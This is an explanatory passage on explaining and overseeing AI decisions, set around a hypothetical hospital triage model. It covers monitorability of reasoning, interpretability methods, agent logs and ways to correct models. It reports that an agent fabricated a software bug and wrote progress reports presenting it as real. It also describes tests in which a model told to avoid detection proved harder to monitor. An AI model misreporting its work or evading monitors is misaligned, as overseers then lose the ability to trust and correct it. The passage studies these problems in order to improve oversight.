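
The hint experiment tests chain of thought where it is least necessary, because copying a suggested answer takes almost no reasoning. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation. Their argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

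A standard language model has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each word it produces, which limits how many consecutive reasoning steps it can take before the next word. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model can reason beyond this limit only by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back. Short problems fit within the limit. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps.

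Suppose the hospital's model had to reconcile two weeks of medication charts and work out whether the combined doses explained a patient's low blood pressure. It would probably have to write out the main steps, and if a doctor found an error in them, there would be a good chance that the error had affected the model's answer. But lowering a risk estimate because of one word takes very little computation, so the model could commit the asthma fault without writing anything about asthma.

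Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. If a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, the text is part of the rationale, though it may omit other influences. If no amount of damage to the reasoning changes the answer, the text may be only a justification.

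How developers build and train a model also affects how informative its chain of thought remains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that problems are harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the model's safety card. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The decrease therefore doesn't show that Astra behaves worse in ordinary use, but it does make reassuring reasoning weaker evidence than it was. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal, but says that auditors also need techniques that look beyond the chain of thought.

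Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that sends the model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next word. This loosens the limit on how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A hospital therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will be as readable as the one it tested.

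### Finding features and tracing circuits

Measurements of internal states don't depend on what the model writes. The difficulty is that a single neuron, one of the network's basic computing units, often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond more closely to one concept each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that finds features and shows how they combine to produce a particular output. It works roughly as follows:

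1. Train a second network to imitate the output of the model's neurons, using features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.
3. For one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph.
4. Remove the least influential parts of the graph, since a full one can have millions of connections.
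5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output moves as the graph predicts.

In the first step, training minimises

Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is the true output of a layer's neurons, ŷ is the imitation and λ sets how strongly to discourage active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average word or word fragment. In the third step, the contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. These contributions add up, like the points in the triage formula.

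One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. Some estimate the rough size of the result, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This supports the idea that the model handles the last digit separately. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

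If asked how it added the numbers, the model might describe the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which would be a good justification for 95. The graph comes closer to a rationale, because changing the features in it changed the answer.

### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps in several ways, and the results don't combine into a single percentage:

- When the features took over from the neurons in a small 18-layer model, they produced the same next word or fragment about half the time. The test left out easy cases, in which the original model was very confident.
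- The imitation of the neurons' output had an error of about 11.5 per cent in the small model and 21.7 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- In one representative graph, features accounted for 80 per cent of the input to the parts that mattered. But only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt.

The rest enters the graph as "error nodes", which affect the output but have no explanation. On prompts unlike ordinary text, error nodes can make up almost the whole graph, so the method may fail on the unusual cases an overseer most wants to understand.

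The graphs also omit how the model selects which earlier words to use, a process called attention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered B because a feature for the correct option was active on that option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of the hospital's model could likewise trace the word "ward" to a feature for "suitable for the ward" without showing why the model classed the patient as suitable.

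People can also mislabel features. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 + 9". They ask how much worse such errors must be for a concept with many shades of meaning, such as refusal. The graphs also take a lot of time and effort to read. The public software *circuit-tracer* lets others try the method on some open models, but a ward doctor could hardly use it during a shift. The method suits a specialist investigating a fault that the safety officer has already noticed.

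### Reading concepts the model has not written

The newer method from Gurnee and colleagues, which they call the Jacobian lens, is quicker to use. It translates the model's internal state at a given layer into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. To build it, the researchers took 1,000 prompts, measured how a small change at that layer would alter the final layer, and averaged the results:

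J = E[ ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer) ]

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state. The list of words comes from multiplying the current h by J and then applying the model's last step, which turns numbers into words. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to put into words, rather than what follows in one text.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readings although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced only the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

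Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly to check whether the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the answer, 8. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

In the hospital, deleting asthma from the notes would show whether the recommendation depended on it. The lens might also show how the model interpreted the asthma. If words such as "mild" or "protected" appeared when the model reached the diagnosis, and swapping them for "danger" changed the recommendation, the safety officer would have good evidence of a mistaken inference. The lens can also show what the written text leaves out. When the researchers committed Claude to an option it had rejected, a capitalised "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings, even though the model usually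 then argued for the option.

The patterns the lens reads never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state, but they can affect its answers more than the rest does. In a further set of two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of the unspoken concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when they stopped it from acting through the readable part. The rate of failed swaps is therefore a better guide than the share of variation to how much of the model's behaviour is unexplained, and even in the best models three swaps in ten failed.

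A concept can also appear in the readings without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They conclude that routine processing can bypass the patterns they measure. The lens could therefore miss the link from asthma to low risk if years of records had made that link routine.

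The readings are also limited because they consist of single words or fragments without the relations between them, so "asthma", "risk" and "lower" don't show what lowers what. Some readings make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the lens for flagging cases for review, but don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

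Both of Anthropic's methods give partial explanations of a model's answer. An intervention can show that an internal concept affected the answer, but a search that finds nothing suspicious may have missed something.

### Following an agent through hundreds of steps

So far the doctor has had to understand one recommendation. Suppose instead that an agent manages the hospital's beds overnight. The agent takes 300 steps to read notes, check which beds are free, message the wards and order transfers. At 20 seconds a step, a doctor would need 100 minutes to read the whole record.

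The reason for a decision may also lie far back in that record. At step 12 the agent reads the example patient's notes and enters "asthma, low priority" in its working list. At step 240 it gives the last intensive-care bed to someone else. "She was low priority" would be an accurate rationale for step 240, but the fault occurred at step 12. An overseer therefore needs a summary short enough to read, a log to check it against, and approval points where the agent has to wait for a person.

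An agent's summary of its own work is also written after the event, and it has the same weakness as the answer to "why?". Gurnee and colleagues tested such summaries with 27 long records of an agent that had searched for software bugs, found none and then created one by editing the code. They put Claude Haiku 4.5 in the agent's position and asked for a brief progress report. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for explicitly presenting the bug as real, the reports averaged 0.25. Additional training reduced this to 0.07. A language model graded the reports, and an average doesn't show how many would have fooled a reader, but the results are still a reason not to rely on the summary alone.

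The log should come from ordinary software that records each action, the data the agent read and the result, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's account. In NIST's terms, the log provides transparency about what happened, but not the reasons for it. The log is more useful for explanation if every claim in the summary cites an entry. The doctor could then trace "low priority" from step 240 back to step 12 and see that it was based on asthma.

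Approval points work best at steps that are hard to undo. If only four of the 300 steps move a patient, the doctor can examine those four properly, whereas approving all 300 would mean reading the whole record again. The agent's confidence is a poor basis for choosing approval points, given how much coding agents overestimated their success. At each point, the doctor needs to see what the agent is about to do, which facts it based that decision on, and what would change the decision.

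But approving transfers would not have helped the example patient, because the agent harmed her by leaving her where she was. The hospital would also need someone to approve the priority list before the agent starts allocating beds, or at least to see who has missed out each time the agent fills the last bed.

Governments have long overseen work that is too complex to repeat. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how US law required expert agencies, whose decisions courts and the public struggled to follow, to keep records, state their reasons and disclose information. This made individual decisions easier to review, but the requirements accumulated until they obscured the decisions they were meant to explain. A recent revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change one number, and the explanation, which was supposed to be concise, ran to 200 pages.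 An AI agent can produce that much text in a night, and confirming that its log exists does not check any of the decisions recorded there.

Caputo also distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. The bed agent's log could fully explain a transfer without recording who approved it, who set the priorities, or which model version was running. He suggests that overseers could use AI to search large records and identify the assumptions that matter, but he is writing about government agencies and notes that such tools would need testing in each field.

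Developers already use automated monitors in this way. OpenAI runs them on the complete records of Astra's internal use, including the chain of thought, and on all external use that involves tools. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, which it may be, but where a monitor relies on the chain of thought, a less monitorable model could also receive fewer flags because the monitor misses more. Telling these explanations apart requires checking a sample of the unflagged runs against what the agent did.

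## Using explanations to correct decisions and models

An explanation that reveals a fault doesn't remove it. Someone still has to change the decision, an input or the model itself, and then check that the change had the intended effect. This work is known as human-in-the-loop correction. For a fault like the triage model's, there are six places to intervene, from the single patient to the whole system:

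| Correction | What the explanation must show | Who has the authority | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | Which fact decided this patient's recommendation | Ward doctor | Did the patient get the bed in time? |
| Correct an input | The values the model used, next to the patient's record | Ward doctor or nurse | Run the model again on the corrected record |
| Edit a term | What the term does to every patient's score | Developer, with the clinical safety officer's approval | List every recommendation that changes, then follow those patients |
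| Retrain with a constraint | Which inputs the model relies on but shouldn't | Developer | Switch the input on and off and see whether the output moves |
| Change the data | How the pattern got into the records | Hospital for its records, developer for the training set | Compare the old and new models for each group of patients |
| Withdraw the system | Whether the fault stops at the part that someone can repair | The person whom the hospital has named for this | Compare outcomes with and without the model |

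The third column roughly follows the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose. A hospital that buys its model may be unable to edit it, so the contract should state who fixes faults and how quickly.

### Correcting a single case

Overriding a model's output and correcting its input can lead to the same care for a patient, but only the correction fixes her record. Suppose again that a clerk ticked the example patient's asthma box by mistake. If the doctor overrides the score of 34, the patient goes to intensive care, but her record still lists asthma. If the doctor corrects the entry, the model returns a score of 40 and recommends intensive care without an override.

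Suppose the patient really has asthma, and the doctor unticks the box because that is the quickest way to get her a bed. She is placed correctly, but her record is now false, and a colleague might later prescribe a drug that is dangerous for people with asthma. The safety officer also loses evidence, since her figures show one fewer patient with asthma and no override. The screen should therefore show both the recorded inputs and their effect, so the doctor can tell a wrong entry from a wrong formula.

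Images and free text have no separate fields that a person can correct. Concept bottleneck models add them by working in two stages. The first stage turns an input, such as an X-ray or written notes, into concepts that people have named, and the second computes the answer from those concepts alone. A person can change a wrong concept and have the model recompute the answer.

The hospital could build one by placing a neural network in front of the triage formula to read the admission notes and fill in age, blood pressure and asthma. If the notes mentioned that the patient's sister had asthma, the network might wrongly record asthma for the patient. The doctor would see "asthma" on the screen, remove it and get 40 instead of 34, without needing to know anything about the network.

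This design helps only when the error is in the reading stage. The scoring stage takes six points off for asthma, and the doctor can't undo that by correcting a concept without entering something false. The score also can't reflect information that no concept covers, such as a note that the patient is getting worse by the hour. A developer could let extra information bypass the concepts, but then correcting a concept might not correct the answer. To find out how well corrections work, the hospital could have doctors correct the concepts for past patients whose right placement is known, and count how many recommendations improve and how many get worse.

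### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

The triage model's fault comes from a real project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers at several US institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

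The project was also testing a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real and, as in the triage hospital, arose because these patients usually went straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

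The networks had learned from the same data, so the researchers assumed that they had picked up the same pattern. They knew of three ways to repair them, and the triage hospital shows what each would do:

- Retrain without the patients who have asthma. The formula would lose its asthma term and otherwise stay the same. But a neural network treated this way would never have seen a patient with asthma, and its output for one would be untested.
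- Remove asthma from the inputs and retrain. Patients of 75 or over with low blood pressure would all score 39.4, with or without asthma, and go to intensive care. This works as long as no other input gives the asthma away.
- Record every patient with asthma as having died, so that the model treats asthma as dangerous. Caruana and colleagues object that this confuses care with death. The triage model would send all 100 patients with asthma per 1,000 to intensive care instead of ten.

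The project nevertheless rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct this by changing its weight for asthma from negative to zero or positive.

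About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a generalised additive model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input affects the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The terms add up to the risk, which g expresses as log odds. The triage formula has the same structure, with three single inputs and one pair. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten pairs, and its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model was little, if at all, less accurate than they were.

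The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers believe that the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it. If they are right, a team that fixed only the asthma problem would have deployed a dangerous model.

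The 2015 paper suggests repairing the readable model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. It doesn't compare these repairs with deleting the feature. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argues that developers should keep suspect features in the model during training, let it become "as biased as it can be", and delete or edit the terms once they have seen what it learned.

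### Editing the triage model

Setting the triage model's asthma term to zero adds six points to the scores of the 100 patients per 1,000 who have asthma. The ten who are 75 or over and have low blood pressure go from 34 to 40, which changes their recommendation to intensive care. No other recommendation changes, because the next-highest score among patients with asthma rises only from 16 to 22. The hospital will need intensive care for 100 patients per 1,000 instead of 90, so it has to find the extra beds before it makes the edit.

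The recommendations can't show whether zero is the right value for the asthma term, because any value from −5 to +12 would give the same ones. The value still matters because doctors also read the score. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe how a physician and a group of researchers used a tool called GAM Changer to edit the real pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and called this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They left that question to further experiments.

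The hospital's old records are unsuitable for checking the repair because they show only how patients with asthma fared with intensive care. On those records, the repaired model looks slightly less accurate. Caruana warns in his slides that a model scores better on test data when it learns such patterns. He adds that the unrepaired pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual care. The model needs repair only if someone will use it to decide on the care.

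A better check is to run both versions on the same patients and list every recommendation that differs. The list should contain only the ten expected patients per 1,000. The safety officer can then follow the patients with asthma who stay on the ward. The repaired formula predicts that 14.9 per cent of them will die, and the old one predicts 8.9 per cent. She would need the outcomes of roughly 200 such patients to tell which prediction is closer, and it would take about 2,200 admissions to get them.

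### How the fault could return through an inhaler

Suppose the hospital also records inhaler prescriptions, and nine in ten patients with asthma have one but no other patients do. If a developer deletes asthma from the inputs and retrains the model, an inhaler prescription will lower the score by 5.9 points. Nine of the ten patients score 34 again and stay on the ward. The fault is also harder to see, because the word "asthma" no longer appears in the formula.

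If the developer keeps both inputs, training gives asthma −6 and the inhaler zero, because a prescription adds no information about a patient whose asthma is already on record. Setting the asthma term to zero then removes the whole fault, which is a good reason to follow Caruana's advice. The 2015 paper explains that removing a feature and retraining changes the terms for any features correlated with it.

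The advice works only if the effects of the two inputs can be separated in the training data. If every patient with asthma had an inhaler, then −6 for asthma and zero for the inhaler would fit the records no better than −3 for each. With −3 for each, changing asthma's value to zero would raise the ten patients' scores to 37. They would all go to intensive care, and a reviewer checking the recommendations would find nothing wrong, even though the −3 for the inhaler would still be lowering their scores.

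GAM Changer helps with this problem. When someone selects a group of patients whose predictions they want to edit, it ranks all the other features by how much their distribution in that group differs from that in the training data. For patients with asthma, an inhaler prescription would top the list, since 90 per cent of them have one, compared with 9 per cent of all patients.

Routine maintenance could also bring the fault back. If the supplier retrains the model next year on the old records, the asthma term will return to −6 unless someone repeats the edit. GAM Changer saves each edit with a note of the reason, so the next developer can at least look up what was changed and why.

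The hospital could instead add a column to the data showing who received intensive care, but all its past patients with asthma received it, so the records still wouldn't show how such patients do without it. The model's predictions for them would have to rest on the assumption that intensive care helps them as much as it helps everyone else. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care to collect better data, so developers have to work with the records that exist.

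### Retraining with a penalty on the wrong reasons

A neural network has no asthma term to set to zero. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change its training instead. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

L = (error in the answers) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The second part contains the penalty. Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert has marked input d as irrelevant for case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities ŷ change with that input. If the network relies on a marked input, the derivative is large and so is the penalty. The number λ₁ sets the strength of this penalty. The last part is a standard penalty on large weights θ.

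The marked inputs stay in the data, and the network can still use them, but training penalizes it for doing so. Ross and colleagues chose this over removing the inputs because experts' marks can be imprecise.

One test used tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. Networks trained in the usual way always learned the corner rule. When training penalized them for relying on the corners, they learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 images with the corners marked as irrelevant, or only 50 if every training batch included some marked images. So a doctor may not need to mark up every record, at least for a fault as simple as this.

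A second test used handwritten digits. An ordinary network got 96 per cent of new images right. The researchers then added a grey patch to a corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent on the training images but fell to 55 per cent on the test images. Ross and colleagues report that explanations revealed the reliance on the patch and that the penalty overcame it.

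When nobody knows which inputs a model shouldn't rely on, one proposed method is to train a network, mark the inputs it relied on most, train another that has to avoid them, and repeat this until accuracy drops. An expert then chooses among the networks that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs. For the triage hospital, this might produce one model that uses asthma and another that doesn't, and a doctor could probably say which she prefers.

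Like deleting a feature, the penalty still lets the network use the inhaler in place of asthma, unless the expert marks both. The penalty also controls only the slope at the recorded values. With a yes-or-no input, the output could be flat near "no" and near "yes" and still drop by six points in between. The developer should therefore check the network by switching asthma on and off for each patient, not by looking at the slopes, which training has already flattened.

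### Letting users explain their corrections

In explanatory debugging, the system shows users the reasons for its predictions, and they correct it by changing those reasons. They don't have to write a penalty into a training program, which few doctors will ever do. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested the approach in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, using a program that resembles an email client and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

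The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. Each started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. A control group of 37 could only move messages to the right folder. The other 40 also saw which words the program used and how much each counted, and could add or remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's weight.

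| | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy (F1) with the program's own word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action (percentage points) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy (F1) when the classifier uses every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the program works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 combines the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there with the share of messages that belong there that the program found. Each correction from the group with explanations improved the program more, and that group understood the program better. Most people in both groups, though, missed that the size of a folder also affected the program's predictions.

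The fourth row of the table complicates the result. The program normally used a short list of words, which the control group couldn't change. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the control group did better because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. When the groups were compared after equal numbers of actions, the control group never did better. Explanations therefore help most when labels are scarce. In a hospital, labels are scarce for the cases that matter most, since only ten patients in 1,000 have the combination that the model gets wrong.

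Hockey and baseball are easy subjects, though, because participants knew which words belonged to which sport and saw the effect of each correction at once. A doctor who changes the weight a model gives to asthma may be mistaken, and might not find out for months.

The study also shows how a correction can fade. The program estimates how typical a word is of a folder from

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

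where F is how often the word occurs in that folder's labelled messages, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums run over all words. Users who drag a bar upwards are raising p. Suppose a word has occurred 10 times and a user adds another 10, so that the correction makes up half the count. Once the word has occurred 190 times, the same correction makes up only a twentieth. Kulesza and colleagues therefore had the program raise p in step with F. Without something similar, a doctor's correction to a model that keeps learning could disappear without anyone having decided to drop it.

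### Repairing a language model through its internal features

If the hospital's language model sent patients with asthma to the ward, a specialist could try to repair it by editing its internal features. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated individual neurons to change objects in generated images or the style of a translation. They caution that such edits affect only a small part of a model's behaviour and are likely to have unknown effects. The Anthropic researchers' more recent swap of "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to a single prompt, but a repair has to work for every future patient.

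For the hospital's model, a repair might go like this:

1. Write pairs of admission notes that differ only in whether the patient has asthma, and keep the pairs that get different recommendations.
2. Find the features that respond to the asthma and push the model towards the ward.
3. Have a doctor judge which of them stand for a good medical reason and which for a bad one.
4. Suppress the bad ones and run the pairs again.
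5. Run the model on its other tasks to see what else has changed.

In step 3, the doctor has to rely on the features' labels, which can be wrong. Step 5 matters because a model may need the same feature elsewhere. Suppressing everything to do with asthma could correct the placements but also stop the model from warning about drugs that can trigger an asthma attack.

Weakening only the link between asthma and low risk would be safer. But the available methods trace only part of what influences an answer, so the fault could persist through other routes, much as it did through the inhaler in the formula. Pairs of notes that mention an inhaler but not asthma would test for this.

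A simpler option is for a hospital to use the language model only to read the notes and fill in the concepts, and to leave the decision to a scoring formula that people can read. Someone could then see the asthma term and set it to zero.

### When a correction makes things worse

Even a careful edit can add errors. The pneumonia model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people thirty years younger, perhaps because so few patients were that old. The physician working with GAM Changer feared that the oldest patients would miss out on care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the model now wrongly predicted death for two of the 28. Those 28 were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer. Anyone who checks an edit should look at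 the patients it affects as well as overall accuracy.

Whether the two new errors make the model worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Physicians who edited a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, preferred false alarms to missed cases. They left in place a suspicious jump in risk at very high blood pressure because it erred on the safe side. Wang and colleagues note that the preference would reverse for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

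People can also "fix" something that was right. In the sepsis model, the risk stayed level across a range of moderately fast breathing rates and varied slightly at higher ones. The physician recognised that the level stretch reflected children with asthma or similar conditions, who breathe fast without needing treatment for sepsis, and chose a tool that kept it. A data scientist working alone might well have replaced the curve with a neater straight line.

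Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about a similar case. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway, one because they thought applicants shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. The task list had suggested the edit, which may have influenced them, but both said they remove odd patterns at work because lenders have to explain refusals to applicants. A duty to explain can therefore lead a company to change a model so that its explanations sound sensible, whether or not the model was wrong.

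GAM Changer can undo any edit and requires users to review all their edits before saving the model. Kulesza and colleagues also insist that corrections be reversible, because users can make predictions worse. These safeguards help only if someone notices the damage, and Wang and colleagues accept that GAM Changer can't prevent harmful or malicious edits. Their study reports no patient outcomes, but they planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital and follow its performance there.

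### When feedback goes nowhere

To correct the model, someone who can repair it also has to learn about the fault. In the triage hospital, a doctor overrides the model and types "asthma" as the reason. The safety officer has to read enough of these notes to see a pattern, the supplier has to reproduce the fault and send a new version, and the hospital has to install it. If any of them fails to act, the doctors will keep overriding the same recommendation.

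Doctors may also stop reporting a model's faults if their reports seem to have no effect. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of thermostats that learn from their users, which found that people gave less feedback once it seemed to have no effect. A hospital should therefore tell its doctors what happened to their reports, including those it rejected. It can test the whole process by reporting a known fault and timing how long the model takes to change.

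Until the model is repaired, the safety officer could withdraw it for patients with asthma and keep it for the other 900 in every 1,000. This is reasonable for the triage formula because she can read the rest of it and see that no other term has the same problem. With an opaque model, she could know about one fault and miss others, like the pneumonia researchers, who knew about asthma but not about chest pain. She should therefore withdraw an opaque model for everyone unless other tests can show that the fault is limited to asthma.

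## Measuring whether overseers catch more errors

Someone has to notice a fault like the asthma term before anyone can repair it. Explanations are supposed to help overseers notice such faults, and a hospital can test whether they do by counting how many of the model's errors doctors catch and how many of its correct outputs they wrongly override. It needs both counts because a doctor who rejected every output would catch every error.

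### Setting up the test

The hospital needs a set of patients on whose right placement experts have agreed. It then compares four ways of placing them:

- No AI: doctors decide from the notes.
- AI alone: the hospital treats the model's recommendations as final.
- Output shown: doctors read the notes, see the recommendation and decide.
- Output and explanation: doctors also see how many points each input added or subtracted.

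A trial can compare the model alone with three groups of doctors: one without AI, one that sees the model's output, and one that also sees an explanation. If doctors who see the output make as many mistakes as the model alone, their checking has not reduced errors. Any further improvement in the group that also sees the explanation is due to the explanation. The group without AI shows what doctors can do unaided. Suppose this group correctly places 80 per cent of the patients whom the model gets wrong, but the group that sees the model's recommendations correctly places only 60 per cent of them. Doctors in the second group have then misplaced an additional one in five of these patients because they relied too much on the recommendations.

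Each group needs different doctors, because a doctor who has seen the explanations knows more about the model afterwards, even without them on the screen.

The triage model is wrong about only ten patients in 1,000, so a doctor who worked through 35 typical cases would probably see none of its errors. The hospital therefore has to add some deliberately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. That design can't show whether explanations also make people accept bad advice. By contrast, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a test with 16 written cases. The AI's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in exactly half of them.

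A drawback of planting many errors is that doctors who see one in every second case may become more suspicious than they would be at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research showing that people's reliance on a system varies with the accuracy they observe.

The hospital should also check that other doctors recognise the planted errors as errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* studied doctors treating simulated intensive-care patients. The researchers first tried their six cases on colleagues and found 93 per cent agreement with their own ratings of what was safe or unsafe.

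Evaluators can also plant errors in explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled which contribution belonged to which input in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. For the triage model, a shuffled explanation might show minus six for age and plus eight for asthma. If doctors accepted as many recommendations with shuffled explanations as with genuine ones, they would probably be reacting to the presence of an explanation and ignoring its content.

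### When an overseer reduces errors

Consider a less accurate model than the hospital's, one that gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The rates below are invented:

| | AI alone | Output shown | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | | 45 of 900 (5%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Errors left | 100 | 40 + 45 = 85 | 60 + 18 = 78 |

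With the explanation, doctors catch fewer of the AI's errors, but they also overrule fewer of its correct outputs, so their final decisions contain fewer errors overall. A hospital that measured only total errors would miss that its doctors had become less likely to notice when the AI was wrong.

In general, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The share of decisions that are wrong after oversight is

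e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and oversight reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w, or equivalently e > w / (c + w)

A doctor who catches 60 per cent of an AI's errors and overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs breaks even, removing as many errors as she adds, when the AI is wrong 7.7 per cent of the time. If the model improves until only 30 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, she catches 18 of those errors but overrides about 48 of the 970 correct outputs, so the total number of errors rises from 30 to about 60. With the explanation, the break-even point falls to 4.8 per cent. At an error rate of 3 per cent she still adds more errors than she removes, but the total rises only to about 37.

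The explanation increases the total number of errors if the AI is wrong more than about 13 per cent of the time, because the additional AI errors that doctors miss then outnumber the wrong overrides they avoid. If the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, 136 errors remain with the explanation and 120 without it.

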